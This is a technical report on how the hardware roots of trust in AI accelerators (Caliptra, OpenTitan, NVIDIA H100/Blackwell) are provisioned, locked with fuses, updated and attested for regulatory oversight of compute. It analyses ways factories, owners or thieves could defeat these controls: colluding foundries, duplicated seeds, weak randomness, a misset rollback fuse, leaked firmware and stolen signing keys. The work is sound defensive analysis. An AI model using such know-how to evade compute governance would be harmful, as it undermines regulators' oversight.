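
Caliptra is a root-of-trust block that designers can build into data-centre processors, including GPUs. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft blog post by Bryankel (2025), says that Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia established it in 2022. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*, by Trippel, Munjal and colleagues, says that Caliptra's lifecycle controller is based on OpenTitan's. The two sequences therefore have much in common.

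CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* has the tester do the following:

1. Move the chip from Raw to TestUnlocked and run the first wafer tests.
2. Write the lifecycle tokens into fuses and finish the wafer tests.
3. Use a token to move the chip to Manuf, the manufacturing state.
4. Write the hashes of the secure-boot keys and have the device secret written too.
5. Ask the chip for a certificate signing request, a file containing its public key and the details to certify. The chip attaches an HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function.
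6. Send the request to the HSM, which checks the HMAC and signs the certificate.
7. Move the chip to Prod or ProdEnd, which closes ordinary debug access.

Caliptra writes the device secret in Manuf, one step before the production state, whereas OpenTitan writes it only after the chip has permanently left testing. How much this matters depends on what a tester can access in Manuf. The guide's text describes debug access as reopening in Manuf, but its table lists access only to the lifecycle controller and, if the chip's designer chooses, a chip-level port. A separate token can open the processor cores to debugging. A verifier would need to know what a particular chip allows and who had the token.

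OpenTitan provides no way to open debug access temporarily after production, because an outsider could use it to take over the chip without the processor detecting it. Caliptra allows temporary access for anyone who can sign with one of up to eight authorised keys. Those keys are useful for finding faults in expensive accelerators, but a regulator should ask who holds them.

The certificate request in step 5 needs some proof of origin. It had none in Caliptra 1.0, and according to the specification, someone between the chip and the HSM could submit their own request. Version 2.0 added the integrity check. The provisioning guide does not explain how the chip and the HSM get a shared HMAC key, so the vendor has to solve much the same problem as with OpenTitan's unpublished function.

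Caliptra also encrypts the seed stored in each chip's fuses. The hardware decrypts it at start-up with a key built into the circuit design and shared by a whole class of chips. A test house that injects the seed therefore doesn't learn the final device secret. The foundry may be able to find the decryption key in the layout, but it doesn't know the seeds. If the test house and foundry combined their knowledge, they could calculate the private key of every chip that received a seed this way.

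Trippel and colleagues set out three arrangements for signing. In all of them the factory's test equipment collects the certificate request.

| Arrangement | Who provisions the device secret | Who signs | What arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor and the owner are the same company | Owner | Owner, at once or later from a secure database | Chips from a process the owner runs |
| A vendor builds chips for one owner | Vendor | Owner, when the chips arrive | Chips with a device secret but no signed certificate |
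| A vendor builds chips for the open market | Vendor | Vendor | Fully provisioned chips |

In the first two cases the owner signs the certificates. This works for protecting the owner's data centre, but it is a problem for a regulator checking on the owner, because an AI company that designs its own accelerators could certify any number of laptops as accelerators. The regulator could ask the factory to send each request to a second HSM, controlled by the regulator, and require both signatures. However, that HSM would need the shared HMAC key to check the requests itself, and anyone with the key can also forge requests. A second government given the key could therefore request certificates for chips that don't exist.

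### What each broken assumption would allow

The assumption that the foundry and the OSAT do not collude is reasonable for a vendor worried about petty theft, but harder to accept when the suspected party is a government. TSMC, SPIL and KYEC are all based in Taiwan, so a foreign state may suspect that one government could order them to cooperate. If the chips were tested at Amkor in Arizona instead, collusion ordered by governments would require a second government to take part, but this would do little to reassure a state that distrusts both. The assumption cannot apply if the same company fabricates and tests the chips.

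If the two companies pooled what they knew, they might be able to calculate OpenTitan's shared authentication key. They could then write a program that imitates a chip, passes the check and receives a certificate. Anyone who obtained the key another way, such as from an employee of the vendor, could do the same.

If every chip of a model shares the same key, a thief who steals it can request unlimited certificates. Giving each chip its own key limits the thief to one false certificate per stolen key. The appliance can reduce the risk further by refusing any device ID that is not on the list from wafer testing, or that already has a certificate. OpenTitan makes collecting that list optional, but a governance scheme should probably require it. A forger would then have to use the ID of a real die, most likely one that had failed its tests.

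A weak random source is harder to notice. Suppose a flaw leaves only 32 bits of each device secret unpredictable, which allows 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities. An attacker who knows how the chip derives its keys can try each one and compare the resulting public key with the certificate, which is not secret. At 100,000 tries a second this takes at most

4.3 × 10^9 ÷ 10^5 = 43,000 seconds ≈ 12 hours

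The attacker then has the chip's private key without ever having been near the factory.

Looking for duplicate keys would probably not reveal the flaw. A batch of 42,000 chips contains about 880 million pairs, and each pair has a one in 4.3 billion chance of sharing a secret. The expected number of matches is about 0.2, so roughly four batches in five would contain no duplicates. Finding the flaw therefore requires examining the generator. A foundry could also weaken the generator by altering its circuit, which no check on the certificates would reveal.

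An operator who controls the appliance's software could also have the HSM sign requests that had failed the authentication check. When the vendor finds out, it can revoke the appliance's intermediate key, but this also invalidates the certificates of every genuine chip the appliance signed for. Using a different key for each site and production batch would limit the loss. Caliptra's fuse map reserves 16 bytes to identify the HSM used in manufacturing, which could help investigators find the affected chips.

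Caliptra's specification describes another attack that is possible when the factory injects the seeds. A dishonest test house could put the same encrypted seed into two chips of the same class. Both chips would decrypt it with the same built-in key and so have the same identity. The second chip would not need to request a certificate, because its owner could copy the first chip's. The test house could do this without the foundry's help and without learning the secret.

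### Physically unclonable functions and second identities

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random differences between chips, even chips made from the same masks. Each chip gives nearly the same output every time, so with some error correction the output can serve as a device secret. Because nobody has to generate the secret elsewhere or store it in fuses, a PUF would prevent the duplicate-seed attack, and the appliance would have no secret to copy.

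A PUF would not solve the problem of when to sign, because the chip still has to send its public key to the HSM, and the HSM still has to check that the key came from a chip and not from, say, a laptop. The test house could also read the PUF's output if the chip allowed access to it while the test ports were open. So a PUF is an alternative to the other ways of creating the secret, but the vendor still needs the authentication step.

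Caliptra also lets the owner add a second identity after delivery. Each chip has two 16-byte slots for new random values, which it combines with the device secret to derive another key. Someone who stole the device secret in the factory cannot calculate this new key. CHIPS Alliance warns that the thief could still impersonate the chip while the owner is registering it, so the owner needs other evidence that the right chip is answering. The method also doesn't protect the chip if someone reads its fuses later, for example during a repair.

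OpenTitan has a comparable feature, in which the chip randomly generates a new secret for each new owner (OpenTitan, *Ownership Transfer*). Interest in such identities seems to be growing. CHIPS Alliance (2026) lists an October 2026 conference talk by Google and AMD engineers on a standard way for data-centre operators to install their own certificates, independent of the vendor's.

These features protect honest owners from dishonest factories. A regulator could use them too, but its inspectors would have to be present when the chip generates the new key, because otherwise the owner could register a key generated on a laptop as the chip's.

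### Counting certificates against chips

The registry gives the vendor a way to notice some of these attacks. Suppose it orders 1,000 wafers with 60 dies each, that one die makes one chip, and that 70% of the dies work:

1,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 42,000 chips

The registry shows 42,600 certificates, one for each device ID, so there are 600 too many.

If the 70% was only an estimate, there may be no fraud, because a true yield of 71% would produce 42,600 working chips. The vendor can't detect a discrepancy this small from an estimated yield and needs the actual number of chips that passed. If that number is 42,000, then 600 of the certificates don't belong to chips that passed. The test house may have certified failed dies, or imitations under the IDs of failed dies.

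The vendor can find out more by comparing the device IDs recorded at wafer test, those on the certificates and those of the chips it received. An ID is suspicious if it has a certificate but no delivered chip, or if it is listed as both certified and scrapped. Comparing IDs also avoids some false alarms, because a chip can legitimately have more than one certificate. A chip that loses power halfway through provisioning might need a second one, and each Caliptra chip has two, one using conventional cryptography and one designed to resist quantum computers.

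OpenTitan's SCRAP state helps a little against a test house that reports working dies as defective. The state permanently disables a chip but can still be read, so an auditor could pick rejects at random and check that the tester had disabled them. Some rejects will be too damaged to respond, so the auditor would have to count those and watch someone destroy them.

Comparing certificates with chips fails completely if the extra chips never receive a certificate. Suppose the foundry secretly prints 20 more wafers. At the same yield they contain

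20 × 60 × 0.70 = 840 working chips

which is enough for more than eleven 72-chip racks. Nobody requests certificates for them, so the registry still matches the official production exactly.

The lifecycle tokens would not stop the foundry from using these chips. It can presumably recover the RAW unlock token from the layout, and it could choose the later tokens itself, because the tester writes them into each die. In a Caliptra-based chip it could also write its own secure-boot key hashes, so that the chip would accept the foundry's firmware instead of the vendor's. Such chips would fail any attestation that required the vendor's certificate, but that doesn't matter to a buyer who never intends to show them to a verifier.

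Finding the extra chips requires counts that don't depend on certificates. Inspectors could count the wafers that enter production, or compare the number of chips with purchases of other parts. For example, AMD uses 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory in each MI455X, its current flagship accelerator. If the 840 extra chips had the same design, they would need 10,080 stacks. Few companies make this memory, so a verifier who could see their sales records might notice the extra purchases, even if the foundry and the test house had both lied.

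One package may contain many dies. The MI455X, for example, has eight compute dies, so a certificate for the whole accelerator does not by itself account for each one. The vendor has to count each type of die separately.

### What accelerator vendors disclose

It is hard to tell from public documents whether any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra. In *Caliptra*, written after the project's announcement in 2022, SemiAnalysis expected Microsoft and Google to require it in all the compute chips they bought for their data centres. Bryankel claims "broad adoption" but names no product. Kelly (2025), in *Azure Secure Hardware Architecture*, lists Caliptra as part of Microsoft's cloud security design without linking it to a particular accelerator. Axiado says it has built Caliptra into its TCU, which is a security chip for servers rather than an AI accelerator.

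Timing may be part of the reason. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a slide presentation, dates version 1.0 to February 2024 and version 2.0, which added the lifecycle and fuse controllers, to April 2025. Chips take years to design, so the first accelerators to follow the full sequence may only now be approaching production. Size is unlikely to be an obstacle, because the whole block needs only about 1.64 million logic gates, which is tiny beside an accelerator with many billions of transistors.

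The leading accelerators have comparable blocks. NVIDIA's H100 has one, and Red Hat (2026) describes the same protections on the newer Blackwell GPUs. AMD advertises a "silicon root of trust" on the MI455X with support for SPDM, a standard for exchanging security messages between devices. AMD helped found Caliptra, but its description of this feature doesn't mention Caliptra.

Neither company appears to publish how its factories provision these blocks. NVIDIA runs a public web service that supplies the certificates used in attestation, as well as a remote attestation service. A verifier can use these to check that NVIDIA's key signed a certificate, but cannot tell from the signature whether the chip generated its own secret, whether a test house could have copied that secret, or how many other certificates the same HSM signed that day.

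Buying a chip with Caliptra would not settle these questions either. The design is public, which helps a suspicious government, but the specification leaves manufacturing security to the vendor. Vendors can use the Caliptra trademark without following the provisioning guide. A regulator would have to write its own requirements for the factory and send auditors to check them, starting with those for the authentication key, because a mistake there could let anyone who knows the key certify chips that do not exist.

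## Signing, loading and locking the firmware

A genuine chip with a valid certificate can still run the wrong firmware. The vendor has to get the governance firmware onto chips in a factory it does not control, then stop anyone from replacing it. A digital signature mostly solves the first problem. The second depends on a few fuses, and a factory that sets one wrongly can make the governance firmware optional without changing any code.

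### From source code to signed file

A compiler turns the firmware's source code into the binary file that the chip runs. Reviewers read the source, so someone also has to confirm that the binary came from it. An independent laboratory can do this by compiling the source and comparing the hashes of the two binaries, provided that the same source always produces exactly the same binary. Caliptra's firmware format (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) makes the right source easier to find because the vendor's signature also covers a record of the exact source version used for each program.

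After the review, the vendor's staff submit the file to the HSM. The HSM can't check whether the firmware is any good, so the vendor should require several people to approve each signature. Caliptra checks two vendor signatures on every file, one conventional and one designed to resist quantum computers, so a thief would have to steal two keys.

LMS, one of the quantum-resistant methods, could also help an auditor check whether the vendor has disclosed every release. Each LMS key can make only a fixed number of signatures, 2^15 = 32,768 with Caliptra's settings, and each signature contains its own number. Using a number twice could let an attacker forge signatures, so the HSM has to keep count. If the count is 41 and the vendor has disclosed 38 releases, the auditor can ask about the other three signatures. Caliptra allows for 32 LMS vendor keys, and the auditor would need the count for each.

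### Loading the file in the factory

The vendor can send the signed file to the factory over an ordinary connection, because the chip checks it on arrival. In the start-up code that CHIPS Alliance describes, a Caliptra chip does the following at power-on:

1. It hashes the list of vendor keys in the file and compares the result with a hash in its fuses.
2. It confirms that the key used for this file is on the list and that no fuse has revoked it.
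3. It checks the vendor's signatures, and then the owner's, on a short header.
4. It uses a hash in the header to check a table of contents, and hashes in that table to check each program.
5. It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in its fuses and refuses anything lower, even if the signatures are valid.

If a factory worker changes one byte of a program, its hash no longer matches the table. If he corrects the table, it no longer matches the header, and if he corrects the header, the signatures are no longer valid. He can still leave the firmware out or load an older signed version, but he cannot write his own version that the chip will run.

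In one of Caliptra's two operating modes, the chip does not have to store its firmware. A controller on the server board, which usually belongs to the server's owner, sends the firmware at every start-up. In that case, the factory cannot permanently install governance firmware. It can only set the fuses that determine which firmware the chip will accept.

The start-up code is in read-only memory, which the foundry prints from the masks. CHIPS Alliance also distributes a "Fake ROM" for testing a design before manufacture, which skips the firmware check by default. A verifier should confirm that the masks contain the real ROM and not the fake one.

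### When encryption helps

Signing firmware does not hide it, so the factory can still read it, copy it and search it for weaknesses. This is mostly harmless for governance firmware, since outside experts need to read the code anyway.

Encryption is useful when the file contains a secret, such as the shared key that a new chip uses to authenticate itself to the provisioning appliance. It can also limit copying, and some microcontroller makers offer encrypted installation to customers who worry that a contract factory will build extra units. In STMicroelectronics' version, Secure Firmware Install, the customer encrypts the firmware and gives the factory an HSM on a smart card. The card supplies each genuine chip with the decryption key in a form that only that chip can use, and it stops after the number of chips the customer has set. A regulator could use this count as one more check on production,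 although it would miss any chips that the factory loaded with other firmware.

Caliptra 2.1 can also receive encrypted firmware for the control processor beside it, and activates that firmware only after decrypting it. The key is hard to store securely, because if every chip has the same key in its circuits, an attacker who takes one chip apart learns the key for all of them. CHIPS Alliance tells designers to assume that any such shared key has low value, which falls to zero within "a number of quarters". Encrypted firmware therefore still needs a signature, since anyone who extracted the key could encrypt their own firmware.

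### The fuses that hold the lock

The table below lists the most important Caliptra settings. They come from the fuse map in the main specification, which CHIPS Alliance has marked as needing an update for version 2.0, and from the newer map in its provisioning guide.

| Setting | What it should be | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the vendor's keys | The hash of the vendor's real list | The chip accepts firmware from whoever chose the other hash |
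| Key revocation | One set bit for each key the vendor has withdrawn | The chip still accepts firmware signed with a stolen key |
| Minimum firmware version | The first release with governance functions, or a later one | The chip accepts earlier releases without them |
| Rollback-disable fuse | Not set | The chip ignores the minimum version |
| Debug-unlock keys | Hashes of keys whose holders the verifier knows | Someone else can open debug access and change running code |
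| Hash of the owner's keys | The hash for whoever must add the second signature | If it is blank, anyone can supply the second signature |
| Lifecycle state | Production | In the "unprovisioned" state, the chip skips the version check and tolerates the wrong vendor keys |

Suppose version 4 of a chip's firmware has no licensing and version 5 introduces it. Two chips leave the factory running version 5 with a minimum version of 5, but on the second chip someone has set the rollback-disable fuse, which turns off the minimum-version check. Both chips have correctly signed firmware and pass every functional test. When their owner tries to load version 4, the first chip rejects it and the second runs it. The owner can use the second chip without a licence for months and reload version 5 before an inspection.

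The fuse has a legitimate purpose, because some vendors prefer to control firmware versions with a separate security chip on the board. Caliptra includes the fuse in its measurements and treats the minimum version as zero when the fuse is set, so a verifier can detect this. But a verifier who compared only the firmware hash would miss it.

The factory can prevent later changes to a group of fuses by writing a checksum for the group, which locks it. In the fuse map in CHIPS Alliance's provisioning guide, the rollback-disable fuse is in the same group as the debug-unlock keys, so one lock protects both. This lock is essential because the main specification also allows the rollback-disable fuse to be set after delivery. The map has room for 16 hashes of vendor keys. An inspector should check the unused slots too, because a factory worker who put the hash of his own keys in one of them might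 later find a way to select it.

The minimum version has to stay unlocked so that vendors can raise it. Each increase uses up at least one fuse. CHIPS Alliance requires room for at least 64 increases and expects vendors to use them sparingly. A vendor that raised the minimum with every monthly release would use up 64 increases in five years and four months, roughly the service life of an accelerator. Raising it only for releases that add governance functions or fix a serious vulnerability would make the fuses last much longer.

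A chip may also have several minimum versions. Caliptra has one for its own firmware and another for the SoC manifest, the signed list it uses to approve the rest of the chip's firmware. If the governance functions are in that other firmware, raising the minimum for Caliptra's own firmware doesn't protect them. In its simpler mode, Caliptra only records hashes of the other firmware, so the accelerator's own start-up code has to reject any that isn't allowed. A verifier therefore needs to know which program contains the governance functions and which fuses protect it.

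Open debug access bypasses all of these checks. To open a production chip, an engineer reads its device ID and a random number from it, then signs both with an authorised key. The signature works only once, on that chip. But if the vendor has put the same key hash in every chip, whoever holds the private key can open them all, one at a time. Caliptra erases its secrets before it opens debug access, and the chip needs a cold restart before it can lock again. An opened chip therefore cannot attest as a normal one, but this matters little to an owner who only wants to run computations on it.

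### One unrestricted release is enough

A firmware signature is normally valid on every chip of a model and never expires, and the file is easy to copy. If the vendor signs a release without working governance functions, and its version number is at or above the minimum the chip accepts, any owner who gets a copy can use it. The release might be a test build that an engineer took home, a special version for one customer, or an ordinary release with a bug. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single flawed release indefinitely on chips they last updated before that release came out. The vendor can publish a fix and ask owners to raise the minimum, but those who want to exploit the flaw will refuse.

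NVIDIA made a mistake of this kind in 2021. That February it launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card designed to run at about half speed when it detected Ethereum mining, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. NVIDIA said the card's hardware, firmware and driver checked one another to stop people removing the limit. In March the company released a developer driver containing internal code that switched the limiter off in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it and could use it without breaking a signature. In May NVIDIA began shipping cards with a revised limiter, but this didn't fix the cards it had already sold.

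Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. That may be true, but a simpler design would not have prevented this failure. A driver runs on the host computer and is easier to replace than firmware, so the case is better evidence about how vendors release software than about how secure chips are.

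Vendors need unrestricted firmware for development. They can sign it with a separate key that only laboratory chips accept, or make it work on one chip only. OpenTitan has an optional feature that could tie firmware to one chip. When someone authorises a new set of signing keys, the authorisation can list fuse values that the chip must have, including its device ID. If it lists the device ID, a test build signed with one of those keys would not run on any other chip.

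Theft of the vendor's signing key is worse than a leaked release because the thief can write new firmware and give it the highest version number the chip allows, so the minimum version doesn't block it. The vendor has to revoke the key by setting a fuse on every chip, and again a dishonest owner will not cooperate. Revocation also blocks every good release signed with that key, so the vendor first has to sign a replacement release with another key. Caliptra has room for four conventional keys in each list.

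In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later published stolen files, including two certificates, with their private keys, that NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them to support older hardware, and security researchers soon found malware bearing NVIDIA's signature. The group also demanded that NVIDIA remove the mining limiter. There seems to be no public evidence that it obtained the keys for GPU firmware, which a careful vendor would keep in an HSM. But the theft shows that a large chip company can lose signing keys, and that a stolen key remains useful for as long as machines accept its signatures.

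### What NVIDIA documents

According to NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL, which Petrie quotes, a device called the CEC provides the H100's code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation. The CEC "authenticates the contents of the GPU firmware ROM" before the GPU may start. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes another component, inside the GPU itself, in both Hopper, the H100's generation, and the newer Blackwell. The FSP starts from memory that nobody can change and establishes the chain of trust before any other firmware runs.

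These descriptions do not make clear how the two components divide the work. The brief's wording suggests that the CEC is a separate chip on the board. If so, a verifier would want to know which component stores the minimum version, because an attacker can replace a small chip on a board much more easily than alter the GPU.

Some of the protections are older than the H100. NVIDIA says that its Turing and Ampere generations added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the chip so that it skips a check. Hopper then added a root of trust on the GPU die and measured boot. Encrypting the firmware may make attacks harder, but it probably also prevents a regulator from reviewing the code without NVIDIA's help.

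There is little published evidence on rollback. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that, for users of its Secure AI features, going back from Hopper server firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier is "not supported". This may mean that the chip refuses the older version, or only that NVIDIA does not help customers who install it. NVIDIA's (2025) datasheet for one of the Blackwell cards, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, lists secure boot with a root of trust as "Yes".

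*NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, by the consultancy Corsec, reports that the H100 passed outside validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment, at the second of four levels. This is useful evidence that the cryptography works as NVIDIA claims, but a regulator cannot tell from it what else NVIDIA has signed.

NVIDIA does not appear to publish how many firmware-signing keys it has, who must approve a signature, who holds any debug keys, how far the minimum version can rise, or whether a fuse can disable the version check. Most chip companies disclose just as little, and NVIDIA might answer a regulator in confidence. Until it does, an outsider can tell that the H100 has the right kinds of lock, but not whether their settings are safe.

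### Signature by the vendor alone or with a regulator

If only the vendor signs the firmware, the regulator has to trust the vendor never to sign an exemption. A chip could instead require signatures from both the vendor and the regulator on each release.

| Threat or need | Vendor signs alone | Vendor and regulator both sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor makes an exempt version for a favoured customer | Chips accept it | Chips reject it |
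| Thief steals the vendor's keys | Thief can write working firmware | Thief also needs the regulator's keys |
| Regulator wants to add a back door secretly | Needs the vendor's signature | Needs the vendor's signature |
| Reviewers miss a bug | Chips accept the release | Chips accept the release |
| Owner loads an old release | Minimum version must block it | Minimum version must block it |
| Urgent security fix | Ready when the vendor is | Waits for the regulator |

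Caliptra already has most of the features a regulator would need to sign firmware, because it checks an owner's signature as well as the vendor's. A regulator could take the owner's place. The hash of the regulator's key would go into the fuses during manufacturing, and since the hash can cover a list of keys, the regulator could change keys later. But cloud companies want the second signature for themselves, to stop a vendor from updating their machines without permission. Adding a third signature would require new start-up code, and therefore new masks.

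Joint signing would also give the regulator a complete list of the releases its chips can run, which it could otherwise get only by auditing the vendor's HSM. A foreign government would find the arrangement less convincing and would probably want its own key.

The main drawback is delay. If attackers are already exploiting a vulnerability, and the vendor has a fix in two days but the regulator's review takes three weeks, customers would be exposed for 23 days instead of two. The regulator could shorten the review by checking only the changes since the last release, but rushing is risky. If the regulator signs a fix that accidentally disables licensing, it can't withdraw its signature, and owners can keep that release until something forces them to raise the minimum version.

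OpenTitan uses a simpler arrangement, in which the chip maker signs the first replaceable stage of the firmware and the owner signs the later stages, so each can update its own part without asking the other. A regulator and a vendor could divide an accelerator's firmware in a similar way, but they would have to share control of the first stage. That stage determines whether the chip checks later signatures, so a vendor that controlled it alone could sign a version that didn't check for the regulator's signature.

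The best compromise is probably to require both signatures on the first stage and the governance code, and only the vendor's on everything else. Most urgent fixes would then go out without delay. This works only if the hardware prevents the other firmware from bypassing the governance code or changing it in memory. The regulator would have to check that before agreeing.

On chips already in use, joint signing relies on the vendor's promise to keep it in place, because the start-up code would still accept a later vendor update that removed the check for the regulator's signature.

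### Updating chips already sold

Installing new firmware on a chip does not stop the owner from going back to the old version. For a chip like Caliptra's, a complete update takes five steps:

1. The vendor signs a release that contains the governance functions and has a higher security version number.
2. The owner installs it, restarts the chip and tests it.
3. The owner raises the minimum version in the fuses, which nobody can reverse.
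4. The owner restarts the chip from cold, so that it reads the new fuse values.
5. The chip sends the regulator an attestation that includes the new minimum.

Owners have a good reason to wait between steps 2 and 3. If the new release crashes on some of their machines, they will want to go back to the old one, and CHIPS Alliance calls the ability to do so critical for the largest cloud operators. A regulator could allow a fixed testing period, perhaps 30 days, and treat a chip as updated only when the regulator has proof of step 5.

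The cold restart in step 4 is necessary because a warm reset leaves the firmware in memory, and Caliptra does not check it again. Otherwise, old firmware could keep running on a chip whose fuses are already set to block it.

Raising the minimum version also needs protection against sabotage. An intruder who could burn these fuses freely might set the minimum above every existing release, and the chip would not start. CHIPS Alliance requires chip designers to authorise changes to fuses after delivery but leaves the method to them. For governance firmware, a sensible choice would be a command signed by the vendor and valid only for a stated version number.

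Caliptra's certificates contain both the firmware's version number and the minimum version set in the fuses, and a regulator needs both. For example, if the governance firmware is version 5 and the minimum is 4, a chip may be running the governance firmware, but its owner can still replace it with version 4. Petrie is not sure whether existing AI chips report the minimum, and suggests adding it to the attestation if they do not. The new firmware could add it if it can read the relevant fuses.

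Owners also need a reason to update their chips. Petrie would prefer a law requiring it. Failing that, he suggests that the US government make updating a condition for favourable treatment of future export applications, or that vendors make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would probably work on large companies that expect to buy more chips. They would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and can keep a chip on its old firmware for as long as the hardware lasts. For new chips, the vendor can avoid the problem by having the factory set the minimum version before the chips reach their owners.

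## Reading and judging a chip's attestation

Most of a regulator's information about firmware on delivered chips will come from signed reports. These reports travel over the owner's network, so a dishonest owner can delay, drop or replace them. Attestation therefore has to work even when the owner controls everything between the chip and the verifier.

### One exchange

For a Caliptra chip, the exchange that CHIPS Alliance describes goes roughly like this:

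1. The verifier generates a nonce and sends it to the chip through the owner's network.
2. The chip signs the nonce with a key that it derived from its device secret, its settings and the firmware it loaded. It returns the signature, the certificates for that key and a log of firmware updates.
3. The verifier follows the certificates back to a key it already trusts, usually the vendor's, and asks whether anyone has revoked them.
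4. It compares the measurements in the certificates with its reference values.
5. It reads the minimum firmware version, the lifecycle state and the debug state.
6. It checks the signature on the nonce.
7. It accepts the chip, rejects it or asks the owner for an explanation.

The nonce stops the owner from saving a good report, changing the firmware, and then sending the old report again. Caliptra allows the final key to sign only while the measurements in its certificate match the chip's current state. A signature on a new nonce is therefore evidence that those measurements are current.

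The verifier has to check the earliest code first, because each program measures the next. The chip's read-only memory (ROM) hashes the first program, which hashes the main firmware, which records hashes of whatever starts later. If the main firmware is malicious, it can record a false hash for any later program. So if the governance firmware loads late, its measurement is only as reliable as all the code that ran before it.

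### How changed code produces a different key

If a chip had only one signing key, malicious firmware with access to that key could sign a report containing the approved firmware's hash. DICE (the Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, avoids this by giving each stage of the firmware its own key. Each stage calculates a secret for the next:

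next secret = HMAC(current secret, hash of the next program)

Anyone who has the current secret and the hash can use HMAC to calculate the next secret, but nobody can work back from the next secret to the current one. Each stage also blocks access to its own secret before the next program starts.

Caliptra turns each secret into a key pair, and each key signs the certificate for the next key. In the table, "FMC" means first mutable code, the first program a vendor can update, and "RT" means the main (runtime) firmware.

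| Key | What the chip derives it from | Who or what signs its certificate | What the certificate shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDevID | The device secret | The vendor's HSM | The vendor certified this chip |
| LDevID | The device secret and any random values the owner has added | IDevID | The key belongs to the same chip |
| AliasFMC | LDevID's secret, the first program's hash and the security settings | LDevID | That hash, the debug and lifecycle states, and the firmware's version and minimum version |
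| AliasRT | AliasFMC's secret and the main firmware's hash | AliasFMC | The main firmware's hash and version |
| DPE | The main firmware's secret and the measurements it has collected | AliasRT | Hashes of other firmware and a record of updates |

Suppose the approved main firmware has the hash 7c41. An attacker finds a flaw in the signature check and loads an altered copy with the hash e09b. The first program now calculates

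HMAC(AliasFMC's secret, e09b)

instead of

HMAC(AliasFMC's secret, 7c41)

and signs a certificate that lists e09b. The altered firmware can sign nonces, but only with the key in that certificate. To get the approved firmware's key it would need AliasFMC's secret, which it never receives.

This doesn't help if an attacker extracts the device secret, because he can then calculate the key for any firmware. It also doesn't help if he exploits a bug in the approved firmware while it is running, since that firmware already has the approved key. If he copies the key, he can sign reports as that version from any computer. The vendor can recover from such a bug by releasing a fixed version, which will have a new hash and therefore a new key. The verifier must then remove the old version from its reference values, or it will keep accepting forgeries made with the stolen key.

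OpenTitan follows the same principle but uses more inputs for the first key. According to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, these include a secret built into the circuit, a hash of the ROM, the lifecycle and debug states, the device ID and a hash of the fuse settings. If someone changes one of those fuse settings, the chip's Creator Identity changes too and no longer matches the vendor's certificate. This exposes tampering, but the vendor would also have to certify the chip again after a legitimate change.

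### Updates between restarts

Data-centre operators like to update firmware without restarting their machines. CHIPS Alliance points out that two chips may both be running version C, although one updated directly from version A and the other ran version B in between. Both chips have the same current measurement, but if B turns out to have a security hole, an attacker may have used it on the second chip to alter data that C inherited.

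Caliptra therefore keeps a running total in a hardware register. Firmware can add to the total but cannot set it to a chosen value:

new total = hash(old total, new measurement)

The chip sends the total in its final certificate, together with the log of updates. The verifier repeats the calculation from the log, and if someone has deleted version B from the log, the result won't match. The log therefore needs no protection. But the total resets whenever the chip restarts from cold, so an owner can remove B from the record by switching the chip off and on.

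### How NVIDIA's attestation works

NVIDIA's remote verification service has supported the H100 since July 2023 and Blackwell GPUs since January 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Releases* (2025). NVIDIA developed its attestation for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. The customer's program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host's operating system cannot read, and checks the GPU before sending it any data. A regulator has a harder problem, because the party it distrusts may be both the customer and the one controlling the machine.

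The most detailed independent account is from researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, ran an H100 in this mode and intercepted calls in NVIDIA's software to extract the reports and certificates. They describe the following check:

1. The verifying software collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy in case someone has tampered with the driver.
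2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
3. It requests a signed report, which contains 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (firmware stored on the GPU board).
4. It downloads NVIDIA's reference files for those versions, checks their signatures and compares the measurements with the permitted values.
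5. If everything matches, the customer can put the GPU to work.

The GPU derives the key that signs the report from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware, much as in DICE. Gu and colleagues could not determine which of the GPU's internal processors derives the key, because NVIDIA names different ones in its public talk and in its patents, and the firmware is closed-source.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service, which distributes the reference files, lists six categories of measurement: fixed hardware settings, firmware and VBIOS, the hardware's state during start-up, its state while running, microcode loaded by the driver, and signed proprietary data. Individual records are harder to interpret. In the example file for a Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide*, the entries have names like "Measurement_0"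 followed by a hash, so an outsider could see from such a file that a record had changed, but not what had changed.

The measurements do not cover the driver on the host computer. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. According to the reply, the GPU signs measurements of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but the driver itself needs a separate check. A vendor should therefore put governance functions in the GPU's own firmware. If any part of them runs on the host, the verifier also needs an attestation from the CPU.

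Confidential computing can provide one. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell systems with Intel processors, where a remote party checks a signed measurement of the virtual machine together with the GPU's report. A regulator could require this, but owners would then have to run their work in confidential virtual machines containing an approved driver.

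### Who decides what counts as approved

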